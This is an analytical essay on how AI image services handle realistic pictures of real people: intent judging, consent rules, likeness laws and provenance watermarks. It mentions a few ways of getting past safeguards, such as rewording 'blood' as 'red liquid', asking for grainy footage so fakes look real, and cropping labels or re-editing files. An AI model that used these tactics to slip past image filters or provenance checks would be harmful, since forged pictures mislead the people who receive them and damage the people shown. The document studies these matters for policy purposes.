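The three policies mostly agree about the damaging uses. They differ mainly on harmless pictures made without permission, such as the surprise card. In that case OpenAI's wording favours the friend, who might not want such a photo to exist, and Google's favours the user. If a model had to apply OpenAI's clause without follow-up questions, presuming consent would allow the forgery as well as the card, while presuming no consent would also stop the mourner from changing her own face.

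### Screenshots with no face in them

A likeness clause is poorly suited to fake chats. The confession chat may contain only a name, message bubbles and timestamps, with no face or voice. OpenAI introduces its two examples of likeness with the word "including", so a name arguably counts too. But professionals who handle such rights usually list names separately. The talent agency CAA, for example, demanded consent for the use of anyone's "name, image, likeness, voice, or creative work" in the statement about Muse Image that Axios quoted.

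Even if an image model made the message that put Melissa Sims in jail, the likeness clause probably would not have covered it, because the image showed only words under her name. OpenAI's bans on deceit and impersonation would have applied, but they depend on the image's purpose.

SpaceXSI's ban on fabricated records and evidence fits a case like this better, since it doesn't require a face. Tongyi's agreement also covers more than likeness. Users guarantee that the text and pictures they enter don't violate anyone's rights to their name, reputation, privacy or portrait. Typing a real colleague's name into a request for a fake confession could breach that guarantee. However, the agreement's requirement to label synthetic content when publishing it refers to audio and video, so a still picture of a chat seems to fall outside it.

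Dreamina's policy has a similar gap for the politician's post. An invented post with a photo of the politician in the corner is arguably an image of a political figure, but one with only a name and an account handle is an image of text. For the text-only post, Dreamina would have to rely on its ban on misinformation that harms individuals or the public, which applies "regardless of intent" but requires harm.

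A company could ban all realistic images of chats and social media posts. OpenAI once had a similar rule against tweet and Instagram generators, according to its policy changelog for 26 February 2021. That rule was probably about written posts, since OpenAI had not yet released an image model to the public, and the current policies don't include it. Software could apply a ban on realistic chats and posts much more easily than a ban on deceit, but the ban would also stop trainers and teachers from making examples for handouts and slides.

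## The view that the model should judge the likely use

People who think the model should judge the likely use believe it can tell a trainer or a teacher from a forger often enough to make flat bans unnecessary. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, set out the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), when the company added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. Jang explained that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

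Jang describes staff catching themselves asking whether people really needed better memes when someone could use the same memes to hurt others. Jang considers that question flawed because it requires an everyday benefit to outweigh a hypothetical worst case, which a joke will almost never do. For example, nobody needs a birthday card in which a lifelong teetotaller looks drunk, and anyone can imagine the picture reaching the teetotaller's employer, so a reviewer who compares the two in the abstract will refuse the card.

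According to Jang, "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. One reason is that each launch reveals uses the staff had never imagined, including some that seem obvious afterwards. Another is that what users lose when a model refuses is hard to see, because the news may cover a harmful picture but not a joke that a user gave up on.

Jang's test for "offensive" requests was whether the staff's discomfort came from their own taste or from a risk of real harm. The model had been refusing requests such as "make this person heavier", which implied that being heavy was offensive. That criticism of the old refusals is fair, but the example is awkward because one of the altered paparazzi photos made Billie Eilish much thinner. A request to change someone's body may come from a man curious about how he would look after a diet or from someone who wants to start a rumour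 about a singer's health.

Jang's team kept stricter rules for anyone under 18. At launch, ChatGPT would not edit uploaded photos of realistic children, and OpenAI tuned its age-estimation software to treat doubtful cases as children. If the woman in Singapore had used ChatGPT under that rule, it should have stopped her from editing photos of Luke's baby niece and nephew, but it would have let her add an invented baby to a photo of Luke. It would also have stopped a parent from adding a party hat to a photo of a toddler.

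Jang expected some people to conclude that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards. The technology site BGR did object to how easily ChatGPT could now make deepfakes. The Decoder, another technology site, suggested that looser rules at competitors such as xAI might be pressuring OpenAI. That may well be true, but a commercial motive wouldn't make the argument wrong.

### From removing names to judging requests

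OpenAI's earlier approach to public figures hardly considered purpose. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrote requests before passing them to DALL·E 3, then OpenAI's image generator. If a user asked for the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, ChatGPT replaced his name with "a political leader". It replaced LeBron James's name with "a professional basketball player". OpenAI also blocked a list of names and used a classifier to remove finished pictures that showed public figures. These measures treated cartoonists and propagandists the same way, even though OpenAI recognised in the same document that the risk from a misleading picture depends greatly on its context and distribution.

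These filters did not need to deal with private people in the same way, because DALL·E 3 worked from text and could not reproduce a face it had never seen, such as that of a user's colleague. The March 2025 generator also accepted photos, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) warned that without safety controls the generator could alter them in ways that harmed the people in them.

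At the same launch, OpenAI stopped blocking images of adult public figures, although those figures could opt out. It gave them the same safeguards as people in uploaded photos. Its examples of prohibited content were violence, hateful imagery, instructions for illicit activities and erotic content. A fake photo of a politician at home with a stranger's baby fits none of these categories. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, called the new policy "much more permissive" than the one for DALL·E.

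OpenAI has not gone back to the 2023 approach. Its system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, from April and September 2026, describe no general block on public figures, but they say that convincing deepfakes of real people violate its usage policies. OpenAI replaced version 2.5 on 4 November, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts usage at 4 billion images a week. At that volume, a model that misjudges even a small share of jokes will refuse many harmless requests, such as those for birthday cards.

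### How the checks look for a purpose

OpenAI's checks came to include intent between its April and September system cards. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes "safety classifiers" that examined each request before it reached the generator. A classifier typically sorts text into categories such as violent or sexual. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes the same step as policy checks based on a language model. A language model can at least try to apply a conditional rule, such as one that allows a realistic picture of a friend only if the friend has agreed.

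The September card also adds the combined analysis of the uploaded photo and the prompt, which is meant to find malicious edits. OpenAI has used a monitoring model since March 2025. The model reasons about a case before deciding instead of matching it against a list. OpenAI described this model in April as trained to reason about content policies, and in September as "trained to reason about prompt intent and content policies".

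OpenAI doesn't define prompt intent, which could mean either the picture the user wants or what the user plans to do with it. A monitor can sometimes work out the wanted picture from the prompt. In 2023, for example, people could ask DALL·E 3 for "red liquid" when they wanted blood, and a monitor that detects the trick can block the request. The planned use is much harder to judge because nothing in the finished picture will confirm the guess. But only judging the use helps with mundane fabrications, because the forger openly asks for the picture and hides only how they plan to use it.

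The monitor may also lack useful context. OpenAI says the monitor checks the text and images provided to the image generation tool. If a user typed "I want Daniel out of this team" ten minutes earlier, the monitor would presumably see that only if ChatGPT passed it along. The chat model is better placed to judge the likely use because it takes part in the conversation. In the March 2025 design, it was the first safeguard and could decline to start the image generator.

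### Safe completion

The software can do something between making a picture and refusing. OpenAI trains models to give as much help as the safety rules allow, which it calls safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what current, battery and wire length will reliably ignite a small firework charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's older model o3 answered in full, but refused outright when the same request used slightly more suspicious words. GPT-5, trained with safe completion, withheld the figures even when the request sounded innocent, but it pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist.

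During training, one grading model scores each answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose the full firing instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is also 0.1. If general advice with pointers to the right manuals scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.6, and training pushes the model towards that kind of answer. But if a user openly states a harmful aim, the model should decline politely, even if it could otherwise have shared the information.

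OpenAI has also applied the method to images. The thinking mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, learned to change requests designed to break the rules so that they were safe. Before any blocking, 6.7% of its test images violated policy, compared with 22.0% in the faster mode.

Safe completion suits questions about fireworks better than mundane fabrications. Yuan and colleagues wanted to judge the answer instead of the user's intent, because users can hide their intent. This works when the answer itself is dangerous, as the wiring details are no matter who asks for them. But a picture of a couple on a sofa contains nothing dangerous, so a grader might give a convincing fake full marks on both scores, and training would then reward the model for making it. To avoid this, the grader has to consider what the picture could lead somebody to believe, which brings back the question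 of purpose. Perhaps that is why OpenAI's image monitor now considers intent, even though the company's method for training chat models was meant to depend less on intent.

Making a picture less believable is the nearest equivalent to withholding the wire length. The model could draw a cartoon or print "example" across the chat.

### What a request can give away

OpenAI's image system cards do not list the signals that suggest deception, but the sample requests and recorded cases point to several. The clearest is a stated plan to send the picture to someone who will take it as real, though this is also the easiest signal for a user to leave out. "I need it for HR" strongly hints at such a plan, and "I want his wife to think he has a baby" makes it almost explicit.

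An incriminating claim is weaker evidence of likely misuse. A fake confession to theft should attract more attention than a fake chat about lunch, but a handout on reporting theft might need the same confession. Some damaging claims don't look incriminating, such as the insults in the message that put Melissa Sims in jail.

A private person's name is stronger evidence of a harmful use when the request also includes details that an invented example wouldn't need. A trainer can call the employee in an example "Daniel", but a forger may want a real employee's surname, his profile photo and the date of a real cash shortage. Some honest users will include such details too, because they want a joke about a friend to be recognisable.

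People who want a generated picture to look real may ask for poor quality. In 2023, OpenAI's testers found that they could make a misleading DALL·E 3 picture more believable by asking for it to look like grainy security-camera footage. People usually want a birthday card picture to look good. Someone who asks for bad lighting, a tilted frame and a thumb over the lens may be manufacturing evidence, or may be making a horror film.

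Earlier turns in the conversation can help separate the two. A user might ask for the sofa picture, then complain that it looks too posed, then ask for the wallpaper from the acquaintance's real living room. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest that the user wants someone to believe the picture is real. Another warning sign is a user who repeats a refused request but leaves out the reason they first gave. The model can't detect this if the user starts a new conversation and the software has no record of the first one.

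OpenAI's general guidance for its models has tended to give users the benefit of the doubt. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes two defaults from the original Model Spec, the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. They told models to assume best intentions and to ask clarifying questions when necessary. The later version covered by *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also includes the advice about questions.

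### Four answers to the confession chat

Suppose a trainer asks for a realistic phone screenshot in which Daniel from accounts admits taking the petty cash. Daniel has agreed and finds it funny, but the model doesn't know that. It has four main options.

If the model complies, the trainer gets her handout immediately. The only appeal of complying is that it doesn't inconvenience honest users, but Daniel bears the risk that the user is dishonest.

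The model could ask what the screenshot is for and whether Daniel knows about it. Answering would take the trainer a few seconds, and she might be irritated at having to explain herself. Questions are a bigger problem for a business that generates pictures automatically through OpenAI's programming interface, because there may be nobody available to answer. Asking is most useful when the reply would change what the model does, and it inconveniences the trainer for no benefit if the model will accept any answer.

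The model could also make the chat visibly fictional by inventing a name and printing "Training example" at the top. The handout would work almost as well, and may even work better, since gossip about Daniel won't distract the staff. The model should tell her about the change so that she doesn't take it for a mistake. Changes like these are a bigger problem for other honest users. A cartoon of the drunk friend is less funny than a photo, and a lesson on spotting fakes doesn't work if the fake has a label.

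This kind of safe completion is easy to undo. A person who doesn't get the wiring details for a firework has to find them elsewhere, but a forger already knows Daniel's name. Anyone can crop off the label and change the name in an ordinary photo editor. The forger could even upload the chat again and ask the image service to replace one word, which reveals little about the forger's intent.

If the model declines, the trainer has to make the chat some other way, perhaps by texting herself from a second phone. She also won't learn from a bare refusal that an invented name would have been acceptable. Yuan and colleagues recommend refusals that include a short reason and an alternative, so she would at least learn how to get a usable handout.

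The invented name seems the best first answer to this request. It gives the trainer nearly everything she wanted and makes a forger do a little extra work. If she explains that Daniel is in on the joke, the model still has to decide whether to believe her.

### Users who lie

The main objection to judging the likely use is that people can lie about it. Somebody who wants Daniel dismissed can claim to be writing a training handout, in the same words the trainer would use, and the software cannot ask Daniel. Users may even learn from refusals which purposes to claim.

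OpenAI conceded part of this in March 2025, when it wrote that many types of abuse are "context-dependent" and that users might harass someone in ways "only apparent to the intended recipient". It said that people could report abuse through its help centre and that it would keep changing its safeguards as new types of abuse appeared. Jang similarly argues, about policy in general, that updating the rules in response to real-world feedback is the purpose of releasing models in stages, not a failure.

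Reporting works better against bullying than against mundane fabrications. The victim of bullying sees the picture and knows what it means. The confession chat goes to Daniel's manager, who has no reason to report a picture that looks genuine, and Daniel may never see it. Even if he does, he probably won't know which service made it. OpenAI also monitors activity after the fact, which might catch a user who requests one confession after another but is unlikely to catch someone who needs only one picture.

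The stronger reply is that a rule immune to lying would have to ignore what users say, which would harm honest users. Jang quotes a colleague, Jason Kwon, who compared a model that refuses everything to a ship that stays in harbour, safe but useless. A service that ignored explanations would have to refuse the trainer and the mourner who wants her own face changed, while the forger could still use a second phone or an open-weight model. A service that takes explanations into account can at least stop people who are careless or angry enough to say what they are planning. Jang doesn't estimate how many forgers this would stop.

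## The view that real people may be shown only with their consent

People who hold this view favour a likeness restriction, a rule that limits depictions of real people whatever the purpose, usually unless those people consent. A person's likeness is the features by which others recognise them, chiefly the face and voice. Under this rule, somebody would have to ask Daniel before the trainer could have a fake confession from him, and nobody would need to work out whether the trainer is telling the truth.

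The first argument for the rule is that the person shown bears most of the risk. If a service misjudges a user's motives, the user still gets the picture and the service loses almost nothing, but Daniel may lose his job. He can't object to the request because he doesn't know about it. Jang worried about the jokes that users give up on without anyone hearing about them, but Daniel's losses can be just as hard to see, since a manager who has stopped trusting him doesn't have to say why.

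Consent is also easier to establish than intent, at least in principle, because Daniel can say yes or no, whereas no software can inspect a motive. He also has information that the trainer and the model lack, such as how his manager would react to such a picture.

Rønde (2026) argues in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes* that people should not lose control of their likeness merely because impersonation has become easy and convincing. In one case, somebody turned a photo from the profile of Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video in which she seemed to speak. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), Stampe found it a violation to see her face and body manipulated, even if the word "satire" appeared at the end.

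### How services have tried to get consent

An opt-out list leaves the work to the person shown, who has to learn that the service exists, prove who they are, ask the company to block them, and then do the same at every other company. OpenAI offered public figures this choice when it loosened its rules in March 2025. This can work for a film star with an agent, because the company can block a name, but it's harder for Daniel, who shares his name with thousands of people. Meta's opt-out for Muse Image avoided this problem by relying on Instagram accounts, but it covered only tagging.

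Sora, OpenAI's video app, made appearing in videos opt-in. Users first captured their own face and voice as a "character", originally called a cameo, and then chose who else could use it. They could withdraw that permission at any time and see every video with their character in it, including other users' drafts. If a colleague with access to Daniel's character had drafted a video of him confessing to theft, Daniel could have found it and deleted or reported it before his manager saw it. He could also have turned on stricter settings against embarrassing situations and major changes to his appearance. But he could not have recalled a copy the colleague had already saved.

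Permission can also cover more than people expect when they give it. Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission* describes how the boxer and influencer Jake Paul opened his cameo to the public. Users posted many clips of him in absurd situations, which drew more than a billion views in six days, and Paul jokingly threatened to sue the people posting them. He was an investor in OpenAI and presumably enjoyed the attention, but someone with an ordinary job might not.

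At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads to Sora that showed a photorealistic person. By March 2026, users could also make videos from photos of friends and family if they attested that the people in them had consented. An attestation may prompt an honest user to ask for permission, and it makes it harder for a dishonest one to claim ignorance later. But it is only the user's word, and the woman in Singapore who invented a family with Luke could easily have given it. OpenAI seems to have recognized this weakness, because it limited these uploads more strictly than characters and watermarked the videos whenever somebody shared them.

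A block on named public figures, like the one OpenAI used for DALL·E 3, doesn't require anyone outside the company to do anything. Sora had one too, with an exception for public figures who had created characters of themselves. Such a block doesn't protect private people like Luke.

Google's complaint form is useful only after a picture exists. Google accepts complaints from adults with a personal account, in regions where it offers a selfie check to confirm that the complainant is the person shown. The complainant must pass this check and upload the picture, and the form won't go through if Google's software finds that Google's AI did not make the picture. After a complaint, Google may restrict the account of whoever made the picture, but it doesn't remove pictures through this process or tell complainants how the investigation is going. Because complainants need a copy of the file, the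 acquaintance in the sofa picture might have to ask an angry husband for it.

| Mechanism | Who has to act | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out list | The person shown, at each service | Mostly public figures | Unclear at OpenAI; Meta withdrew the tagging feature that its opt-out covered |
| Verified permission | The person shown, before anyone else can use their likeness | Anyone, if the service refuses all other faces | Ended when Sora closed on 26 April 2026 |
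| Uploader's attestation | The user | People whose acquaintances are honest | Sora's version ended on the same day; Tongyi's user agreement includes a similar guarantee |
| Block on named public figures | The company | People on its list | Dreamina bars political figures; OpenAI describes no general block for its image generator |
| Complaint form | The person shown, after finding the picture | Adults with a copy of a picture made by Google's AI | Google's form is open |

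Sora's face enrolment, the mechanism that gave private people the most control, no longer exists. It also applied only to video. While it was in place, ChatGPT edited uploaded photos of adults without any such step.

### The actors' complaint in October 2025

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, dated 30 September 2025, says the app would block videos of real people unless they had opted in through a cameo. But within weeks, the actor Bryan Cranston had alerted the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA to possible abuses, and two large talent agencies, United Talent Agency and CAA, had protested publicly. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* reports that OpenAI responded by announcing an opt-in policy that would let all artists, performers and other individuals decide whether and how users might simulate them.

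That is close to what the system card had already promised, so the pressure seems to have made OpenAI restate and tighten its rule more than adopt a new one. OpenAI didn't publish enough to show how well the original blocks had worked. Its tests covered six categories of content, and only the one for sexual material mentioned likeness. The checks stopped 98.4% of the unsafe videos in that category. OpenAI gave no figure for ordinary videos of people who had not agreed to appear.

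Dead people could not opt in, and OpenAI at first let users depict them freely. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. changing his "I Have a Dream" speech and of Mr. Rogers greeting the rapper Tupac Shakur. OpenAI removed videos of King after his estate complained, and it let estates ask for a block. Rosenberg objects that this left families and individuals to search the internet for misuse that OpenAI could have prevented. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs SAG-AFTRA, likewise told NPR that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material. Daniel would be even less able to do so than a union with a paid staff.

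The actors' interests differed slightly from Daniel's, though. United Talent Agency asked for compensation as well as control because its clients sell the use of their faces. Daniel, who has nothing to sell, just wants not to be shown.

### Telling whose face it is

Any mechanism that doesn't rely only on the user's word has to match a face to a person. It is easier to check whether two pictures, such as a selfie and the image in a complaint, show the same person than to search among everybody for the person in a single picture.

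A service can avoid the hard version by refusing every face except those of people who have enrolled and given this particular user permission. It then needs to store only the faces of enrolled people. The drawback is over-refusal, meaning that the service also declines harmless requests. It would turn away a user restoring a portrait of her great-grandmother, and Daniel himself if he had never enrolled.

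To block images of only the people who object, the service needs their faces on file, so private people would have to give an AI company pictures of themselves to stop it from using their faces. To contact whoever appears in an upload and ask for consent, it needs a database of nearly everyone's faces. Privacy rules discourage building one. Illinois and Texas restrict the collection of biometric data, and the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet.

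Such a database would also make mistakes. Suppose it held 100 million faces and the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons. A single search would return about 100 wrong people:

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100

The service could demand a closer match, but then it would miss more of the right people, especially in dim party photos.

Nobody has settled how closely a picture must resemble someone to count as showing them. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for sexual images, where some offences also depend on whether a picture shows a real, identifiable person. They found no guidance on how similar a generated picture must be, or on which features count. Edits are simpler, because a face swap or a retouched photo keeps part of a real person's appearance. A face generated from scratch may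 resemble someone only partly, and perhaps by accident.

Mai and colleagues discuss a study that used a similarity score to match synthetic faces to real ones in the training data. The study found matches in every dataset, but some of the matched pictures had no visible face, and human reviewers disagreed about whether the faces in others looked alike. Other research suggests that human judgements of identity differ from computed scores, although it used faces made with older techniques. Forensic examiners can also identify people by tattoos, skin marks or the veins in a hand, but it is unclear whether these features remain reliable in synthetic pictures.

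Human judgement should decide whether a mundane fabrication shows a particular person. A husband who gets a picture of his wife on their sofa will recognise her even if the face is slightly off, because he also recognises the sofa. A similarity score does not take the sofa into account, so a service that relied on one could approve the picture as showing nobody in particular.

### Likeness law in Denmark and the United States

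Stampe introduced Denmark's bill on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year, so it was not in force in early December. The bill follows a broad political agreement from June 2025, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). An earlier draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026. It required consent to publish realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The bill protects all citizens and adds rules for artists' performances.

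The main purpose of the Danish plan is to get platforms to take pictures down quickly. Someone who finds a fake of themselves could report it as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, and a platform that ignored such reports could face fines. The Danish culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, acknowledges in its outline of the plan that the picture could stay visible in other countries.

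This would help someone in Luke's position, whose pictures were on Instagram. It would do less for the victim of the sofa picture, because a message to one husband probably doesn't count as publication. The bill also covers only sharing, so an image service could still make the picture.

The American NO FAKES Act would go further. It would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas, according to Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) adds that platforms would have to remove replicas that the person shown had not licensed. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate, but it had not become law by early December.

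The bill's supporters include OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and the talent agencies, but its sponsors present it as more than a law for celebrities. A statement in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) mentions students as well as songwriters. Opponents worry about its effect on speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms. The vote was unanimous, but three Republican senators raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

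Both bills treat a likeness partly as intellectual property, which is an odd fit for private people. Copyright normally protects something a person has made, which a face is not. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights*, accept that Denmark's aim is well-intentioned but consider its use of copyright law fundamentally flawed. A licence makes sense for an actor negotiating with a studio, but Daniel objects to the confession chat because it is false and could get him sacked.

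### The Canadian finding on Grok

Canada's privacy commissioner got closer to that objection by treating a fake picture as information about the person in it. PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses, defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published on 11 June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that a deepfake meets this definition even when everything it shows is untrue, because it appears to be about a specific person.

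xAI and X replied that users make the pictures and bear primary responsibility for them. They also argued that people use Grok for personal and artistic purposes, so the companies had no duty to obtain consent, and they acknowledged having no process for obtaining it. The office disagreed. The companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, so they had to make sure that the people shown had consented.

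The investigation covered only sexualised images, and the office said it had not examined deepfakes in general. Its conclusion that companies need express consent therefore doesn't automatically apply to a picture that makes a friend look drunk, but the test behind that conclusion could. Under the office's guidelines, companies must generally get express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person wouldn't reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. Few people who post a party photo expect a stranger to edit it to redden their cheeks and half close their eyes, and the office counts lost employment opportunities as a relevant harm. The birthday card is a harder case because a close friend might well expect that kind of joke.

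Samra, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, concludes from the case that developers may be held responsible for foreseeable misuse of their systems. For now, the findings may have little practical force. The companies rejected them, and the office still considered the complaint unresolved when it published its report. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said his office lacked the powers to enforce the law effectively.

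### Satire and news

A consent rule without exceptions would let politicians veto jokes about themselves. The Danish draft therefore exempted imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power or social criticism. The exemption would not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation". A member of the Danish parliament asked the minister how the government would prevent unintended effects on free expression. Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

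A court can do this because it sees what somebody published, along with the caption and the audience. An image service that allowed satire without consent would again have to guess at motives. Defenders of consent can fairly reply that the Danish bill covers only realistic imitations. Most satire works well as a cartoon, and a picture that could pass for a photograph is the riskiest kind a satirist can ask for.

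News organisations can make a similar adjustment. If a court bars cameras, a newspaper can print a drawing of the defendant, as newspapers have long done, and no reader will mistake it for a photograph. Reporting on fakes is harder, because an article that exposes an altered photo of Miley Cyrus may need to show it, and a law against sharing the photo could require her permission. The Danish draft's exceptions don't include news reporting, although "social criticism" might cover such an article.

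Historical pictures raise the question of who can consent for the dead. The Danish draft protects people for 50 years after death, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. King died in 1968, so the videos that upset his family would fall outside that period. Robin Williams's daughter begged fans to stop sending her Sora videos of him. He died in 2014, so imitations of him would need consent until 2064.

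### Family photos and group pictures

Most edits of family photos would fail a strict consent rule for ordinary reasons. Parents can consent for a toddler, but nobody can ask great-grandparents who have died, and a relative with dementia may not understand the question. Accepting the uploader's attestation of consent is a sensible compromise because the uploader usually does speak for the family, but it would also allow edits by a relative who wants to use the picture in a custody dispute.

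Group pictures have too many people to ask. Suppose a couple want to brighten a wedding photo with 40 guests in it, and each guest independently has a 95% chance of replying and agreeing. The chance that all of them do is only about 13%:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

A defender of consent would probably reply that the service could require consent only from people whose appearance or behaviour the edit changes. Brightening the photo of 40 people would then need no one's permission, while closing one guest's eyes would need that guest's permission.

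This works for the drunk friend and the smiling mourner. It works less well for invented settings, because a user can put a colleague in a casino on a working day without altering his appearance. The rule would have to cover any edit that changed what viewers would believe about a person, including where they were and with whom. Applying it would also take judgement, but that is easier than judging motives, because software can at least detect that an edit has put a glass in someone's hand or a baby in his arms.

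### Chats with no face in them

The confession chat is the hardest of the five sample requests for this view, for the same reason that OpenAI's likeness clause doesn't cover it. Sora's characters feature would have had nothing to check, and Google's form wouldn't help Daniel. The Danish and American bills wouldn't help him either, because they protect only appearance and voice.

Adding names to the rule would help less than it seems. A service that needed Daniel's consent would first have to know which Daniel the user meant, if any. It could refuse to make any realistic image of a chat with a full name at the top unless the person named had agreed, but a forger can use only a first name and rely on the manager to work out who it is.

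French law may offer more protection. According to the IP Helpdesk, France's criminal code covers generated visual or audio content that represents a person's "image or words" without consent, if its artificial nature is neither obvious nor stated. A fake chat is visual content and represents someone's words, although a French court might decide that "words" means only speech. The Canadian approach is also promising, because a false confession under Daniel's name, with his workplace and the date of the missing cash, looks like information about an identifiable individual whether or not his face appears. The commissioner's office has not ruled on such a case.

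Defenders of a consent requirement can accept this gap and still keep the requirement for faces. Luke's schoolmate needed his photos to make her story believable, and a service that accepted only verified faces would have rejected those photos.

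## The view that images should be made, marked and answered for later

People who hold this view would let Luke's schoolmate make her pictures. They think the harm began when she told her followers that the family was real. They conclude that an image service should make what users ask for and record in the file that AI was involved, and that the law should deal with anyone who passes the picture off as real.

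The best argument for this view is that a court can learn far more than an image service about how a picture was used. It can read the message that came with the picture, find out who received it and ask what happened next. A trainer's handout and a forger's attachment may be the same file, but a rule that applies when somebody sends the picture lets the court treat them differently.

Marking also burdens honest users very little. The birthday card can stay a realistic photo, the trainer can use Daniel's name, and the couple can edit their wedding picture without writing to 40 guests. Marking doesn't depend on users telling the truth, because the service marks the forger's picture whatever reason the forger gives.

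Societies already let people use many tools freely and hold them responsible for misuse afterward. A stationer doesn't ask whether customers plan to write anonymous letters, and if someone sends one, the police look for the sender. The comparison is imperfect because a stationer sells only the paper, while an image service makes the image itself. Perhaps for that reason, the big companies don't rely on marking alone. OpenAI, for example, marks its images and also refuses some requests.

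### How the marks work

Content Credentials are a small record, called a manifest, stored in the image file. The manifest can list the tool that made the image, when it was made and any later edits. The software also calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the image. It adds the hash to the manifest, then signs the manifest with a private key that only the company should hold.

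Another program checks the credentials by recalculating the picture's hash and comparing it with the one in the manifest. It then uses the company's public certificate to check the signature. If both checks succeed, the reader knows that the company signed this record for this exact picture. Camera manufacturers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs, so a picture with credentials isn't necessarily fake.

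An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. In a simple textbook version, the software has a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, and it makes each pixel one step brighter or darker accordingly, on a scale of 0 to 255. Nobody would notice. The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its value in the pattern and averages the results. In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses nearly cancel out, whereas in a marked one the average is about 1. Suppose the picture has a million pixels and their brightness typically varies by 50 steps. Chance alone would usually move the average by only about 0.05:

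50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05

A result of 1 is twenty times that, so the detection can be very reliable. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it also spreads a faint signal across the pixels. A watermark generally carries less information than a manifest.

Viewers can read a visible label without software, but a forger can easily leave it out. ChatGPT adds one only when the user asks, for example by typing OpenAI's suggested wording, "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image". Someone making an image to deceive a colleague's manager is unlikely to ask. Anyone can also type a false label onto a genuine photo, whereas forging a company's digital signature would require its private key.

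### What OpenAI's verification service can establish

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it was also adding SynthID watermarks, in partnership with Google. It wanted both because metadata can hold more detail, while a watermark is more likely to remain after a screenshot. That day it also previewed a public website where anyone can upload a picture to check for either signal. The service now accepts audio files and PDFs too, and developers can build the check into their own software.

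If the husband uploaded the sofa picture and the service found a signal, he would know that the file had come through OpenAI's tools. He would learn very little if it found nothing, because the picture might have lost its marks, or it might have come from Grok or a phone camera, and the service checks only for OpenAI's signals. OpenAI therefore draws no conclusion from a negative result.

People may also read too much into a positive result. OpenAI warns that a positive result doesn't confirm that a picture is accurate or presented in the right context, or identify who made it or why. The service looks for signs that OpenAI's tools "processed" a file, which can include a light edit. A teenager who really was filmed vaping could upload a still from the video, ask ChatGPT to tidy up the background, and show her coach that the new file carries OpenAI's marks. The result would be correct, but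 the coach might wrongly conclude that she had never vaped.

Wu and colleagues stress that information about a file's origin doesn't verify the event it shows. They want people to consult authenticated records and check through an independent channel before making consequential decisions. For the deputies in the Sims case, that would have meant asking the phone company about the message before arresting her.

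### The duty to mark pictures

The EU requires companies that provide image generators to add machine-readable marks to their output and make those marks detectable, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Both dates have passed, so every image service the Act covers should now be marking its pictures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

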